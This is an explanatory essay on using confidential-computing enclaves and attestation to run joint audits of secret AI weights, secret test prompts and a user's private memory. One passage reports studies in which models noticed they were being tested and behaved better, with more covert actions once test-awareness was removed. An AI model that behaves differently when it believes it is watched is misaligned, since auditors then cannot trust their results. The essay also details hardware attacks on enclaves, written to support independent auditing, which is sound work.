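# Confidential Computing Enclaves for Joint Tests of Proprietary AI Weights and Private User State

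## What has to stay secret in a joint test, and from whom?

Confidential computing means processing data in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the company running the machine cannot read or alter what happens there. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who would rather not have to trust them. Since 2024, a few AI developers and outside evaluators have also used enclaves for tests in which the developer keeps its model secret and the evaluator keeps its questions secret. Many AI assistants now store information about their users, so testing an assistant as a particular user experiences it would add a third secret, the information stored about that user.

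Suppose an assistant has kept notes on a woman for eight months. They record her job, her weekend hikes, a depression in the spring and the money trouble that came with it. An auditor wants to know whether the notes change how the assistant answers dangerous or distressing requests. The auditor could send the same requests with and without the notes and compare the answers. But this would ordinarily require the woman to reveal her notes or the developer to reveal its model weights, and both have good reason to keep them secret.

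*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with invented people. The team fed the long, harmless chat histories of ten personas to five memory systems, ran each system on five language models, and sent each combination harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm and medical advice. An automatic judge, which the team had checked against human annotators, counted the answers that gave usable help with something harmful. The average share of such answers rose with memory in all twenty-five combinations. The smallest relative increase was from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2. On self-harm requests alone, DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%, depending on the memory system.

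Nobody had planted anything malicious in those memories. The researchers' explanation is that an innocent detail can make a request seem innocent, as when an assistant that remembers a user's hikes mistakes a request it should refuse for a question about campfires. When they added chats on one theme, such as depression or financial strain, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on the same theme and held steady or fell for others. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models, so the exact figures will not apply to those. The dependence on theme is a bigger problem for an auditor, who can learn little about one real person's notes from an average over invented personas. The notes most worth testing may also be the ones that person would least like a stranger to read.

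### What a system keeps about its user

User state is whatever a deployed system keeps about one user and can use in later answers. The four kinds are memory notes, past chats, indexed files (documents or mail the system has prepared for searching) and weights adapted to that user.

ChatGPT has the first three. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes saved memories, which the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, from a setting that lets it draw on past conversations. OpenAI lists the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library and connected apps as places where the same fact may be stored, so a user who wants ChatGPT to forget something has to check all of them. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. An auditor who copied only the saved memories would therefore be testing an assistant without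 some of the information the user's own assistant can draw on.

Notes, chats and files are all text and reach the model in much the same way. Software selects passages that seem relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls this external memory. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine its behaviour, stay the same for every user.

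Per-user weights alter the model itself, usually through a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the main ones. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary user, Sarah, who prefers code examples to prose. She can read, correct or delete this preference if it is stored as a line of text, but an adapter contains no such line and only makes the model tend to answer her in that way. (*MAPLE* also describes another form of user state, the hidden states and caches that build up during a conversation, but these typically vanish when the session ends.) According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), memory in weights is hard to audit, hard to delete from and takes a lot of compute to update, and most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect. Researchers still work on storing memory in weights, and *RPMem* (2026) reviews several methods, including Profile-to-PEFT,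 which generates a personal adapter from a written profile.

User state stored as text is much easier to handle in a joint test than state stored as an adapter, because anyone can copy text from one machine to another. An adapter works only with its underlying weights, and its matrix sizes follow the sizes of the model's layers, so it reveals something about both the developer's design and the user.

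### Five parties and their secrets

The developer owns the model. The user is the person the state describes. The auditor writes the test and reports on it. A cloud host owns the computer the test runs on, and a chip maker designed the processors and vouches that they are genuine.

| Secret | Who holds it | Who must not see it | What a leak would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference code (the software that runs the model) | Developer | Auditor, user, cloud host | Let others copy the model or run it without its safeguards |
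| Notes, chats and files | User, and usually the developer's service too | Auditor, cloud host, and the developer's staff where the service promises not to look | Expose the user and the people she has written about |
| Per-user adapted weights | Usually the developer's service | Auditor, cloud host, and the user so far as they disclose the model's design | Expose both the user and the model |
| Test prompts and grading code | Auditor | Developer, user, cloud host | Let the developer train for the test, or spread hazardous questions |

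The chip maker appears nowhere in the table because it should see none of this, yet every other party depends on it.

In the user's row, who must not see the notes depends on where they are stored. With most commercial assistants, the developer already has them on its own servers, and OpenAI told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it might use their content, including memories, to improve its models unless they opted out. A test of such a service has to hide the user's state from the auditor and reveal nothing new about her to the developer. If the notes are stored on her phone or in a private AI cloud (a service that answers requests inside enclaves so that its operator should not see them), the test has to hide them from the developer too.

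One company can also fill several roles. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Google DeepMind provided the model and Google Cloud provided the machine. Unlike an unrelated host, a host that is also the developer has a motive to look at the auditor's questions. If an auditor tests an assistant through its own account and is willing to disclose that account's history, there is one fewer secret to protect.

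Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the two-party conflict in set notation. Let P(M) be what the model owner M wants to keep private and R(E) what the evaluator E requires from it. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. If what the evaluator wants to keep private, P(E), also overlaps with what the model owner requires, R(M), the problem is mutual. The model owner may not want to read the test questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get that is to watch the test. A user U whose information the model remembers adds another private set, P(U), which also overlaps with R(E) because the evaluator needs the remembered information to study its effect.

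### Why an outsider, and how deep a look?

The developer has the model and often the memory, so it could run the comparison alone. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that audit themselves, given the record of self-auditing in other industries. They want independent auditors to have deep but secure access to non-public information. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, which must be a real concern for a memory that grows with every conversation.

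There is a reasonable case for telling developers how their models are tested. After an outside group tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues quote this remark and reply that developers can tell evaluators more about the model without learning more about the test. That seems right, though they concede that evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

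How much an auditor can find depends on the depth of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and may include permission to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the auditor's own data. White-box access exposes the weights and all the internals, including activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would change the output).

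*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these depths with information and time to make three access levels, each of which includes the access below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including written reasoning and versions without safety training | Minimal: system prompt, list of safeguards, topics in the training data | At least 20 |
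| AL2 | Grey-box: word probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning | Substantial: tool settings, methods of internal tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning to a goal the auditor sets | Comprehensive: make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but this is their own interpretation. Practice has lagged well behind. Two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and as of January 2026 no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert,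 2026), a report that Google supported, adopts the same three levels and lists what each would give access to, from query outputs to the computing infrastructure. Neither that list nor Charnock and colleagues' description of the levels includes a user's stored memory.

Black-box access would be enough to compare the model with and without the notes. The argument for deeper access is that models sometimes notice a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% once the experimenters removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning. It also cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, where probes of the model's internals found unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. Apollo Research tests models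 for deception and so has a stake in wider access, but black-box access alone would not have allowed either experiment. Memory might also affect whether a model notices a test, because an account with no history might look like a test and months of real notes might make it look like ordinary use. This is a guess that a joint test could help check.

### Why the ordinary arrangements fail

Most outside evaluators work through the developer's API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach the model, so their prompts arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. Some developers promise certain customers that they will retain nothing, but the evaluator cannot confirm this. The worry is partly that test questions will end up in training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training of roughly half of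 31 models. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test responded to the risk of leaks by running OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and holding back the fully private one.

A developer that learns the auditor's method can undermine a test even if the questions stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer usually knows when a test is under way, so it would not need software to detect one. Deeper API access can let an auditor study activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but the developer then sees the auditor's techniques as well as its questions.

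If the developer hands over its weights instead, the developer bears the risk of exposure. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. A developer cannot recall a leaked copy. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

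Exporting the user's memory to the auditor has the same defect, but the loss falls on a private person and on the friends and relatives in her chats, who never consented. Removing the sensitive parts first would spoil the test because, if Guo and colleagues are right about themes, the passages on illness, debt or loneliness are the ones that change the answers.

Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. The intermediary would have to win the trust of companies reluctant to give up control, and it would hold every secret at once.

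### A machine in the intermediary's place

The auditor does not need to read the weights or the notes, only the result of a calculation that takes weights, notes and test prompts as inputs, which eases the conflict a little. An enclave runs such a calculation in a way that all the parties can check and none can observe. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which person is richer and deletes everything. Before sending a balance, each uses a signed report from the hardware, called an attestation, to check that the enclave is running exactly that program. The chip keeps the balances encrypted in memory. In a test of an AI system, the developer would send weights, the auditor prompts and the user her notes. Checking the program is harder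 in this case because the inference code and the grading code may also be secret, so the parties cannot simply read each other's programs.

Two of the three secrets have been combined in an enclave before. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes commercial services meant to hide weights from the cloud operator and users' inputs from the model provider. The trials of 2024 and 2026 combined a developer's weights with an evaluator's prompts but left out user memory. None of these arrangements removes the need for trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud host and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. If the developer is also the host, the auditor's questions sit on the developer's own machines, and their secrecy depends on the chip and its maker.

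## How does an enclave hide weights and user data while a model runs?

Encrypting a file protects it only until somebody needs to use it. To answer a prompt, a computer has to combine it with the model's weights, and both must be unencrypted. In the 2025 design paper *Confidential Inference Systems*, the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the AI developer Anthropic judge that methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are too immature for large models. Confidential computing decrypts the data only inside the processor and the GPU, and keeps it encrypted everywhere in between.

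Suppose the auditor wants to ask the assistant one question and give it a few of the woman's notes. The weights, the question and the notes would pass through the following places.

| Place | State of the data | What protects it there |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and network | Encrypted | Keys that the host does not have |
| Memory chips of the main computer | Encrypted | A key inside the processor |
| Inside the processor | Readable | The processor's isolation of the virtual machine |
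| Bounce buffer and link to the GPU | Encrypted | Keys shared by the virtual machine and the GPU |
| GPU memory and cores | Readable | The GPU's firewall and its physical packaging |

### From the disk to the processor

The weights start as an encrypted file on storage that the cloud host controls. The enclave has no connection of its own to the outside world, so the host's software has to pass the file in. To get the decryption key, the enclave sends a key service a signed report describing its software. The service returns the key in a form that only this enclave can open. The host keeps its copy of the encrypted file, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could store such a copy for years in the hope that someone finds a way to decrypt it.

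The question and the notes also arrive encrypted over the network. In a joint test, the auditor and the user would each have to encrypt their part with a public key from the enclave's signed report, so that only the enclave could decrypt it. If a service decrypted the question and the notes before passing them to the enclave, the host could read both.

The enclave here is a confidential virtual machine, a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Normally the hypervisor, the host's software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, can read everything in their memory. TDX and SEV-SNP prevent this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key. An encryption engine on the processor chip encrypts the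 machine's data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The processor manages the keys. A hypervisor that copies the machine's memory or reads its registers (the processor's small working stores) therefore gets only encrypted data, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a prototype private AI service built on TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

Disks, network cards and GPUs usually read and write a computer's memory directly, without involving the processor. The host controls these devices, so TDX and SEV-SNP bar them from the virtual machine's private memory. Software in the virtual machine has to encrypt anything meant for a device before putting it in separate, shared memory.

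The barrier protects only against access from outside the virtual machine. The operating system, the NVIDIA driver and the inference software all run inside it, alongside the readable weights and notes. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection as well. Researchers have found flaws that allow such a takeover in both TDX and SEV-SNP, and Intel and AMD have had to issue updates to fix them.

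### From the processor to the GPU

A disk or network card can store or transfer encrypted data without decrypting it, but a GPU has to decrypt the data to compute on it. NVIDIA introduced confidential GPU mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so that data could be decrypted safely inside the GPU. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine.

When the machine starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it and a security processor on the GPU use SPDM, a protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys, to establish a shared master secret that the host does not know. From this secret they derive separate keys for different jobs. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100, of which 32 belong to the copy engines, the units that move large amounts of data in and out of the GPU. Each copy engine uses different keys for incoming and outgoing data. A counter also changes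 with every message, so the GPU would reject an encrypted block that the host had recorded and sent again.

A block of weights would then make the crossing as follows, on Gu and colleagues' reconstruction:

1. The virtual machine encrypts the block with a session key and copies it into the bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can read.
2. A copy engine fetches the encrypted block over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices.
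3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block and decrypts it into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that confidential mode closes to outsiders.

The question and notes follow the same route. The GPU works out the next token (a word or part of a word), encrypts it and sends it back through the bounce buffer, repeating this until the answer is complete. Loading a large model can mean moving a terabyte of weights at the start, but after that only a few kilobytes cross for each token, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs a private AI cloud on this hardware.

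Confidential mode also restricts other ways of reaching data on the GPU. Without it, the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers and read its memory directly. Gu and colleagues read every position in an H100's register space, about 4.2 million of them, with the mode off and then on. The share that returned a non-zero value dropped from 7.94% to 0.02%, which still left 1,042 positions. NVIDIA has not published what all of these do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to remain readable. Inside the GPU, a computing core that has accessed protected memory can no longer access unprotected memory. Data leaves through the copy engines, which encrypt it first. The GPU also wipes its memory and deletes the session keys before the rest of the system can see that memory again.

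The weights and notes are unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works. On the H100, this memory is stacked in the same sealed package as the chip, so there is no exposed wiring to probe. A thief would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues think would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. They count this among the attacks that confidential mode does not try to stop. Verma and Drean list the H100's memory among the parts left unencrypted. *OpenPcc* describes it as encrypted, but that fits Gu and colleagues' account less well. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses external memory chips and encrypts its traffic with them, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), which supports the explanation that the H100's memory is left unencrypted because it is inside the package.

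Packaging may be enough to protect a company's customer records, but it may not be enough for frontier weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite five security levels for model weights defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The top two, meant to withstand state-backed thieves, call for enclaves that include protection against physical attacks. A tightly sealed package hinders such thieves but does not encrypt the weights.

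### What the host can still do

The host can switch the machine off, and none of TDX, SEV-SNP or confidential GPU mode guarantees that a job will finish. A developer that was also the host could halt a test it suspected was going badly. But it would be guessing from outside the enclave, and the auditor would know that the test had stopped.

The host can also see how much encrypted data moves, and when. An encrypted question with eight months of notes attached is longer than the same question alone. Unless the software pads both to the same length, the host could probably tell which runs included the woman's memory.

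Gu and colleagues looked for subtler traces by intercepting the traffic between the driver and the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its commands but not their headers or the pointers that show which command comes next. An attacker can find these by scanning memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. By changing the pointers, the attacker might be able to repeat, reorder or skip commands without decrypting them. The researchers also timed small transfers that the driver makes while managing the GPU. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so timing reveals some information about size. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA.

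None of these findings exposed weights or prompts. But Gu and colleagues could not fully examine their route, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, and important parts of CUDA are closed-source. They saw CUDA fetch the right keys and inferred how it should use them, but recorded the route's security as unknown. This is the most important gap in the public evidence on confidential GPUs. There is no sign of a leak there, but a developer, auditor or user who relies on the encryption of that traffic is largely trusting NVIDIA.

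### Doing without the bounce buffer

The bounce buffer exists because the GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory. TDISP, also called TEE I/O, can give it that access. The GPU first proves its identity and condition to the virtual machine, which then accepts it as part of the enclave. After that, the GPU can read and write private memory directly, and hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. This removes the extra copy and the need for the processor to encrypt the data in software. The host could still count and time the traffic on the link.

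Every part has to support this, including the processor, GPU, hypervisor and operating system. Intel and AMD published designs for their processors in 2023. On the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested, the feature was disabled or unavailable. In June 2026, Verma and Drean wrote that support was still to come in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of these servers. Their own service would run faster with it, so they have reason to follow its progress. An auditor planning a test on the hardware they describe should expect to use the bounce buffer.

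### From one GPU to a rack

Large models do not fit on one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them (640 GB) could not hold such a model unless the developer compressed the weights further.

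When several GPUs share a model, they exchange partial results many times for every token, mostly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. How well confidential mode protects these exchanges depends on the GPU generation.

| Hardware | GPUs in one enclave | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
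| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72 | Encrypted |

On Hopper, the eight-GPU mode assigns all the GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. This keeps other users out of the group but does not encrypt data passing between the GPUs. Someone with physical access to the connections might therefore read the partial results, and the switches have to be trustworthy too. This probably puts the user and the auditor at more risk than the developer, because the GPUs load their shares of the weights at the start and afterwards exchange mainly values computed from the prompt. *OpenPcc* cites studies that reconstructed users' prompts from the intermediate values that AI services keep in memory.

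Hopper's eight-GPU mode also has a weakness for long tests. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list no way to change the encryption keys while the machine is running. The counter that protects each transfer can run out, which crashes the application, and the remedy is to restart the virtual machine. A test lasting the 20 or more working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend would need planned restarts on this hardware, and the developer would have to release its weights again after each one.

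Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic themselves, so the switches carry only ciphertext and no longer have to be trusted. Because the switches cannot read the data, they cannot do arithmetic on it, and software that used them to add up partial results has to leave that work to the GPUs. In August 2025 NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now gives the maximum as eight. Verma and Drean have shown that this works in practice by running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, across eight Blackwell B300 GPUs in confidential mode.

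Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the enclave to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The Vera processor has its own confidential computing, which NVIDIA lists as absent from Grace, the processor used in Blackwell racks of the same size. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has gone into production. The evidence for its protections so far consists of NVIDIA's description, repeated by the trade press. Nobody has yet published a study of Vera Rubin like the one Gu and colleagues made of the H100.

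Vera Rubin would also change whom the parties have to trust. In a Hopper server, Intel or AMD makes the processor that protects the virtual machine, and NVIDIA makes the GPU. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes the processor, the GPU and the switches, so a mistake or a dishonest employee at one company could affect the whole enclave. But an attacker who needs only one weak component would have fewer suppliers to target. I don't think either arrangement is clearly safer.

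A single rack should be enough for a joint test that only puts questions to a model. Its 72 Rubin GPUs have up to 288 GB of memory each, or about 20,700 GB in total, while a model of three trillion parameters would take up 6,000 GB even at two bytes per parameter. An auditor needs one working copy of the model, not the thousands that serve a developer's customers. Fine-tuning the model can take several times as much memory and might need more than one rack.

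Connecting many confidential machines is harder. Large clusters usually let a network card read GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 list it as incompatible with confidential mode, so each GPU has to send its data through the bounce buffer to its virtual machine, which encrypts the data again for the network. Vera Rubin's network hardware, ConnectX-9, can encrypt traffic between GPUs in different machines at high speed. But NVIDIA describes the enclave as rack-scale, so a job spread over several racks would presumably involve several enclaves. The parties would then have to check each one before sending it their secrets.

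### Two ways to bring in an accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In the first, which they call native support, the accelerator (a GPU or a similar AI chip) has its own isolation, encryption and signed reports. NVIDIA's confidential mode is an example. The second design connects an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the main processor.

Native support comes in two versions. In the stricter one, only the accelerator holds the decryption keys, and the main processor just passes along encrypted data. An attacker who took over the main computer's operating system and drivers would therefore learn little beyond the size and timing of the transfers. NVIDIA's GPUs use the other version, with one enclave on the processor and another on the GPU. The processor's enclave decrypts everything and encrypts it again for the GPU, so any flaw in the software running in that enclave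 could expose the weights, notes and questions.

The stricter version fits a joint test badly because the programs that choose which of the woman's notes to add to a question, and that grade the answer, normally run on the main processor. Unless somebody rewrote them to run on the accelerator, the test would still need an enclave on the main processor.

In the bridged design, the accelerator needs no confidential mode. The processor or hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the enclave, for instance by allowing only the enclave's processor cores to use it. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, can serve as the enclave. This is simpler, but it puts the entire operating system and its background services inside the protected area, which gives an attacker more software to attack.

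Either way, the data crosses from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the design is not fully secure, and that the accelerator would still need some protections of its own, such as isolated memory and disabled debugging tools. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers reconstructed models by eavesdropping on memory and PCIe traffic. A developer testing a small model on its own premises might accept that risk. But in a joint test on a cloud company's machines, the host's technicians can reach the link between processor and accelerator, which would carry the weights, the notes and the auditor's questions unencrypted.

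## How do the parties check the enclave before handing over secrets?

From outside, a server that falsely claimed to be an enclave would look the same as a real one. Bursell, who directs an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, explains in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that a customer who uses an enclave because she distrusts the host cannot take the host's word that the enclave exists. Attestation provides a report signed by the chip, which the developer, the auditor and the user would each check before sending a secret.

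### From the chip's key to a signed report

The check depends on secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from one of the maker's chips. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a signed report no longer proves anything if the chip's secrets leak or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips.

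When the confidential virtual machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before running it. Measuring a file means computing its hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The virtual machine's firmware measures the operating system, for example, which measures the programs that run on top of it. The machine can fold all these hashes into one running value:

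new value = H(old value ‖ H(next layer))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one string after another. Changing any layer, or the order in which the layers load, changes the final value. A malicious program cannot remove itself from the record, because the layer below hashed it before letting it run.

The virtual machine then asks for a report. On Intel hardware, it gets one from the TDX module, Intel's software for managing confidential virtual machines, and passes it to a separate enclave on the same host, which signs it (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026). An Intel certificate covers the signing key. The signed report, which Intel calls a quote, contains the measurements and a field for the virtual machine's own data, which it uses to connect the report to one particular conversation.

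### Why the report needs a nonce and a key

Suppose the host starts the agreed software on Monday and saves the report. On Tuesday it starts an altered version that copies the auditor's questions to disk, but sends the auditor Monday's report, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this replay, the auditor first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a report that contains it, which rules out any report made before the auditor chose the number.

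A nonce does not prevent redirection. The host can forward the nonce to a real enclave, collect a fresh report and pass it to the auditor with the host's own public key. The auditor would then encrypt the questions with that key, and the host could read them. *OpenPcc* points out that such a report proves that a sound enclave exists but not that the key belongs to it.

To tie its key to the report, the enclave generates a key pair when it starts, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report field reserved for the enclave's own data. In *OpenPcc*, this field contains the SHA-512 hash of the nonce followed by the public key. The client computes the same hash from the nonce and the public key it received, and stops if the result differs from the hash in the report. If they match, the client combines the enclave's public key with its own private key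 to derive the session key that will encrypt the data. The host cannot substitute another public key because the hashes would no longer match, and changing the hash in the report would invalidate the signature.

These two defences overlap. Once the report includes the key, the host gains little by replaying Monday's report, because Monday's private key disappeared with Monday's virtual machine. The nonce still matters if that key has leaked, or if Intel has since found a flaw in the processor's firmware. *OpenPcc* lets clients reuse a report for up to five minutes, because producing one takes about two seconds and a busy service would otherwise spend that time on every request. A joint test involves few connections, so each party could demand a new report with its own nonce for each one.

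Most software encrypts its connections with TLS, and engineers have struggled to fit attestation into it. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) put the binding information in the server's certificate, where a client could check it locally. *TEE Anchor* (2026) contrasts robust designs, which bind the report to something like that certificate, with weak ones, which bind it only to a nonce. If the design is weak, an attacker can open one connection to the enclave and another to the client, use the same nonce in both, and read everything that passes between them.

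Sources disagree about how many products are vulnerable to relay attacks. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, three researchers told an internet standards group in January 2026 that every current design that attests during TLS's opening handshake is vulnerable. Their list included Meta's Private Processing and Cocos AI's own product, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. *TEE Anchor*, however, reports that an attack on a robust design works only if a private key leaks. The two accounts may differ because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can steal. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also traces some of these attacks to stolen credentials that a server reuses, and proposes binding the attestation report to data that exists only for the current connection. The parties to a joint test could avoid much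 of this risk by encrypting their secrets directly to the enclave's attested key, as *OpenPcc* does, whatever connection carries them, although a stolen private key would defeat this protection too.

### Comparing the values and releasing the keys

Each party compares the report with a list of values it will accept, so the check is only as strict as that list. For example, *OpenPcc*'s client confirms that debugging is off, because a debugger could read the enclave's memory. But it also accepts processors with the status "OutOfDate", whose firmware lacks Intel's latest fixes. Accepting them would be hard to justify for a frontier model's weights, and a developer could require a minimum firmware version instead. *OpenPcc* is also unclear about how much software its client checks. Its security analysis covers the kernel and the application, but the only virtual machine field in its list of checks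 is a hash of the firmware. A client that checked no other software might accept an altered program loaded on top of approved firmware.

A mismatch can occur without an attack. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that one mismatched record may cause GPU attestation to fail, a known fault that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. The parties should agree beforehand how to handle such failures, because a team that has waited weeks for a test will be tempted to ignore the error.

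If the values match, the key service, also called a key broker, can release the decryption keys. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe one that the company Manifold Labs uses to rent out computers belonging to anonymous owners. Key release works as follows:

1. Manifold encrypts a virtual machine's disk with a random key and calculates the measurement that the machine should produce when it starts. The broker stores the two together.
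2. The owner downloads the encrypted machine and starts it. A small program that runs early in the startup sends a quote to the broker, which forwards it to Intel's verification service.
3. If Intel's service confirms the quote and the measurement equals the stored one, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use.

If the owner has altered the kernel, the measurement differs and the disk stays locked.

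A joint test would need three such decisions. The developer's broker would hold the key to the weights, the auditor's would hold the key to the questions and grading code, and the woman's phone could hold the key to her notes. Trask and colleagues want each participant to verify the report independently. The agreed program would have to protect whichever secrets arrived first, and delete them if another party refused to take part. Nobody can take back a released key. A developer who changed their mind could refuse the next request, but the running enclave would still have the weights.

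A report that passes all these checks still does not show where the machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, consider this a serious omission, because an attacker who runs the enclave on private premises can tamper with its hardware in ways a guarded data centre should prevent. They propose binding the report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip, to show that the enclave is running on a machine in a particular data centre.

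### One machine, two reports

The processor's measurements do not cover the GPU, so the GPU produces its own report, which a program inside the virtual machine usually checks. Gu and colleagues traced this check on an H100. The GPU creates the key that signs its reports by combining a secret key from the factory with measurements of its firmware. The checking program follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA. It uses its own stored copy of the last certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a fake, and checks with NVIDIA that none of the others have been revoked. The report has 64 records, with hashes of components such as firmware and settings. The program compares these with lists of approved values that NVIDIA publishes and signs. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to its ready state.

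If the developer received the two reports separately, the host could send a valid processor report from one machine and a valid GPU report from another, then run the test on a GPU with confidential mode switched off. Both signatures would pass verification, but the host could read the weights. NVIDIA's GPU reports do not identify the virtual machine that the GPU is serving, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025). An attack called TEE.fail, which also forges the processor's report, exploits this omission by "borrowing" a report from a GPU that the attacker runs.

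The usual solution is to make the GPU's report part of the processor's. Manifold's software puts NVIDIA's report in the quote's free field, so that one signature covers both. *OpenPcc* sends both reports to Intel's verification service, which returns a single signed token, and Intel (2026) documents the same combined check for H100 and B200 GPUs. *C8s* (2026) calls the processor the "trust anchor". The combination works because the processor has measured the software inside the virtual machine that collects the GPU's report. If the host altered that software to insert a borrowed report, the processor's measurement would change. *PAL\*M* (2026) likewise requires the virtual machine to get its evidence directly from the GPU, because the host chooses which GPU to attach.

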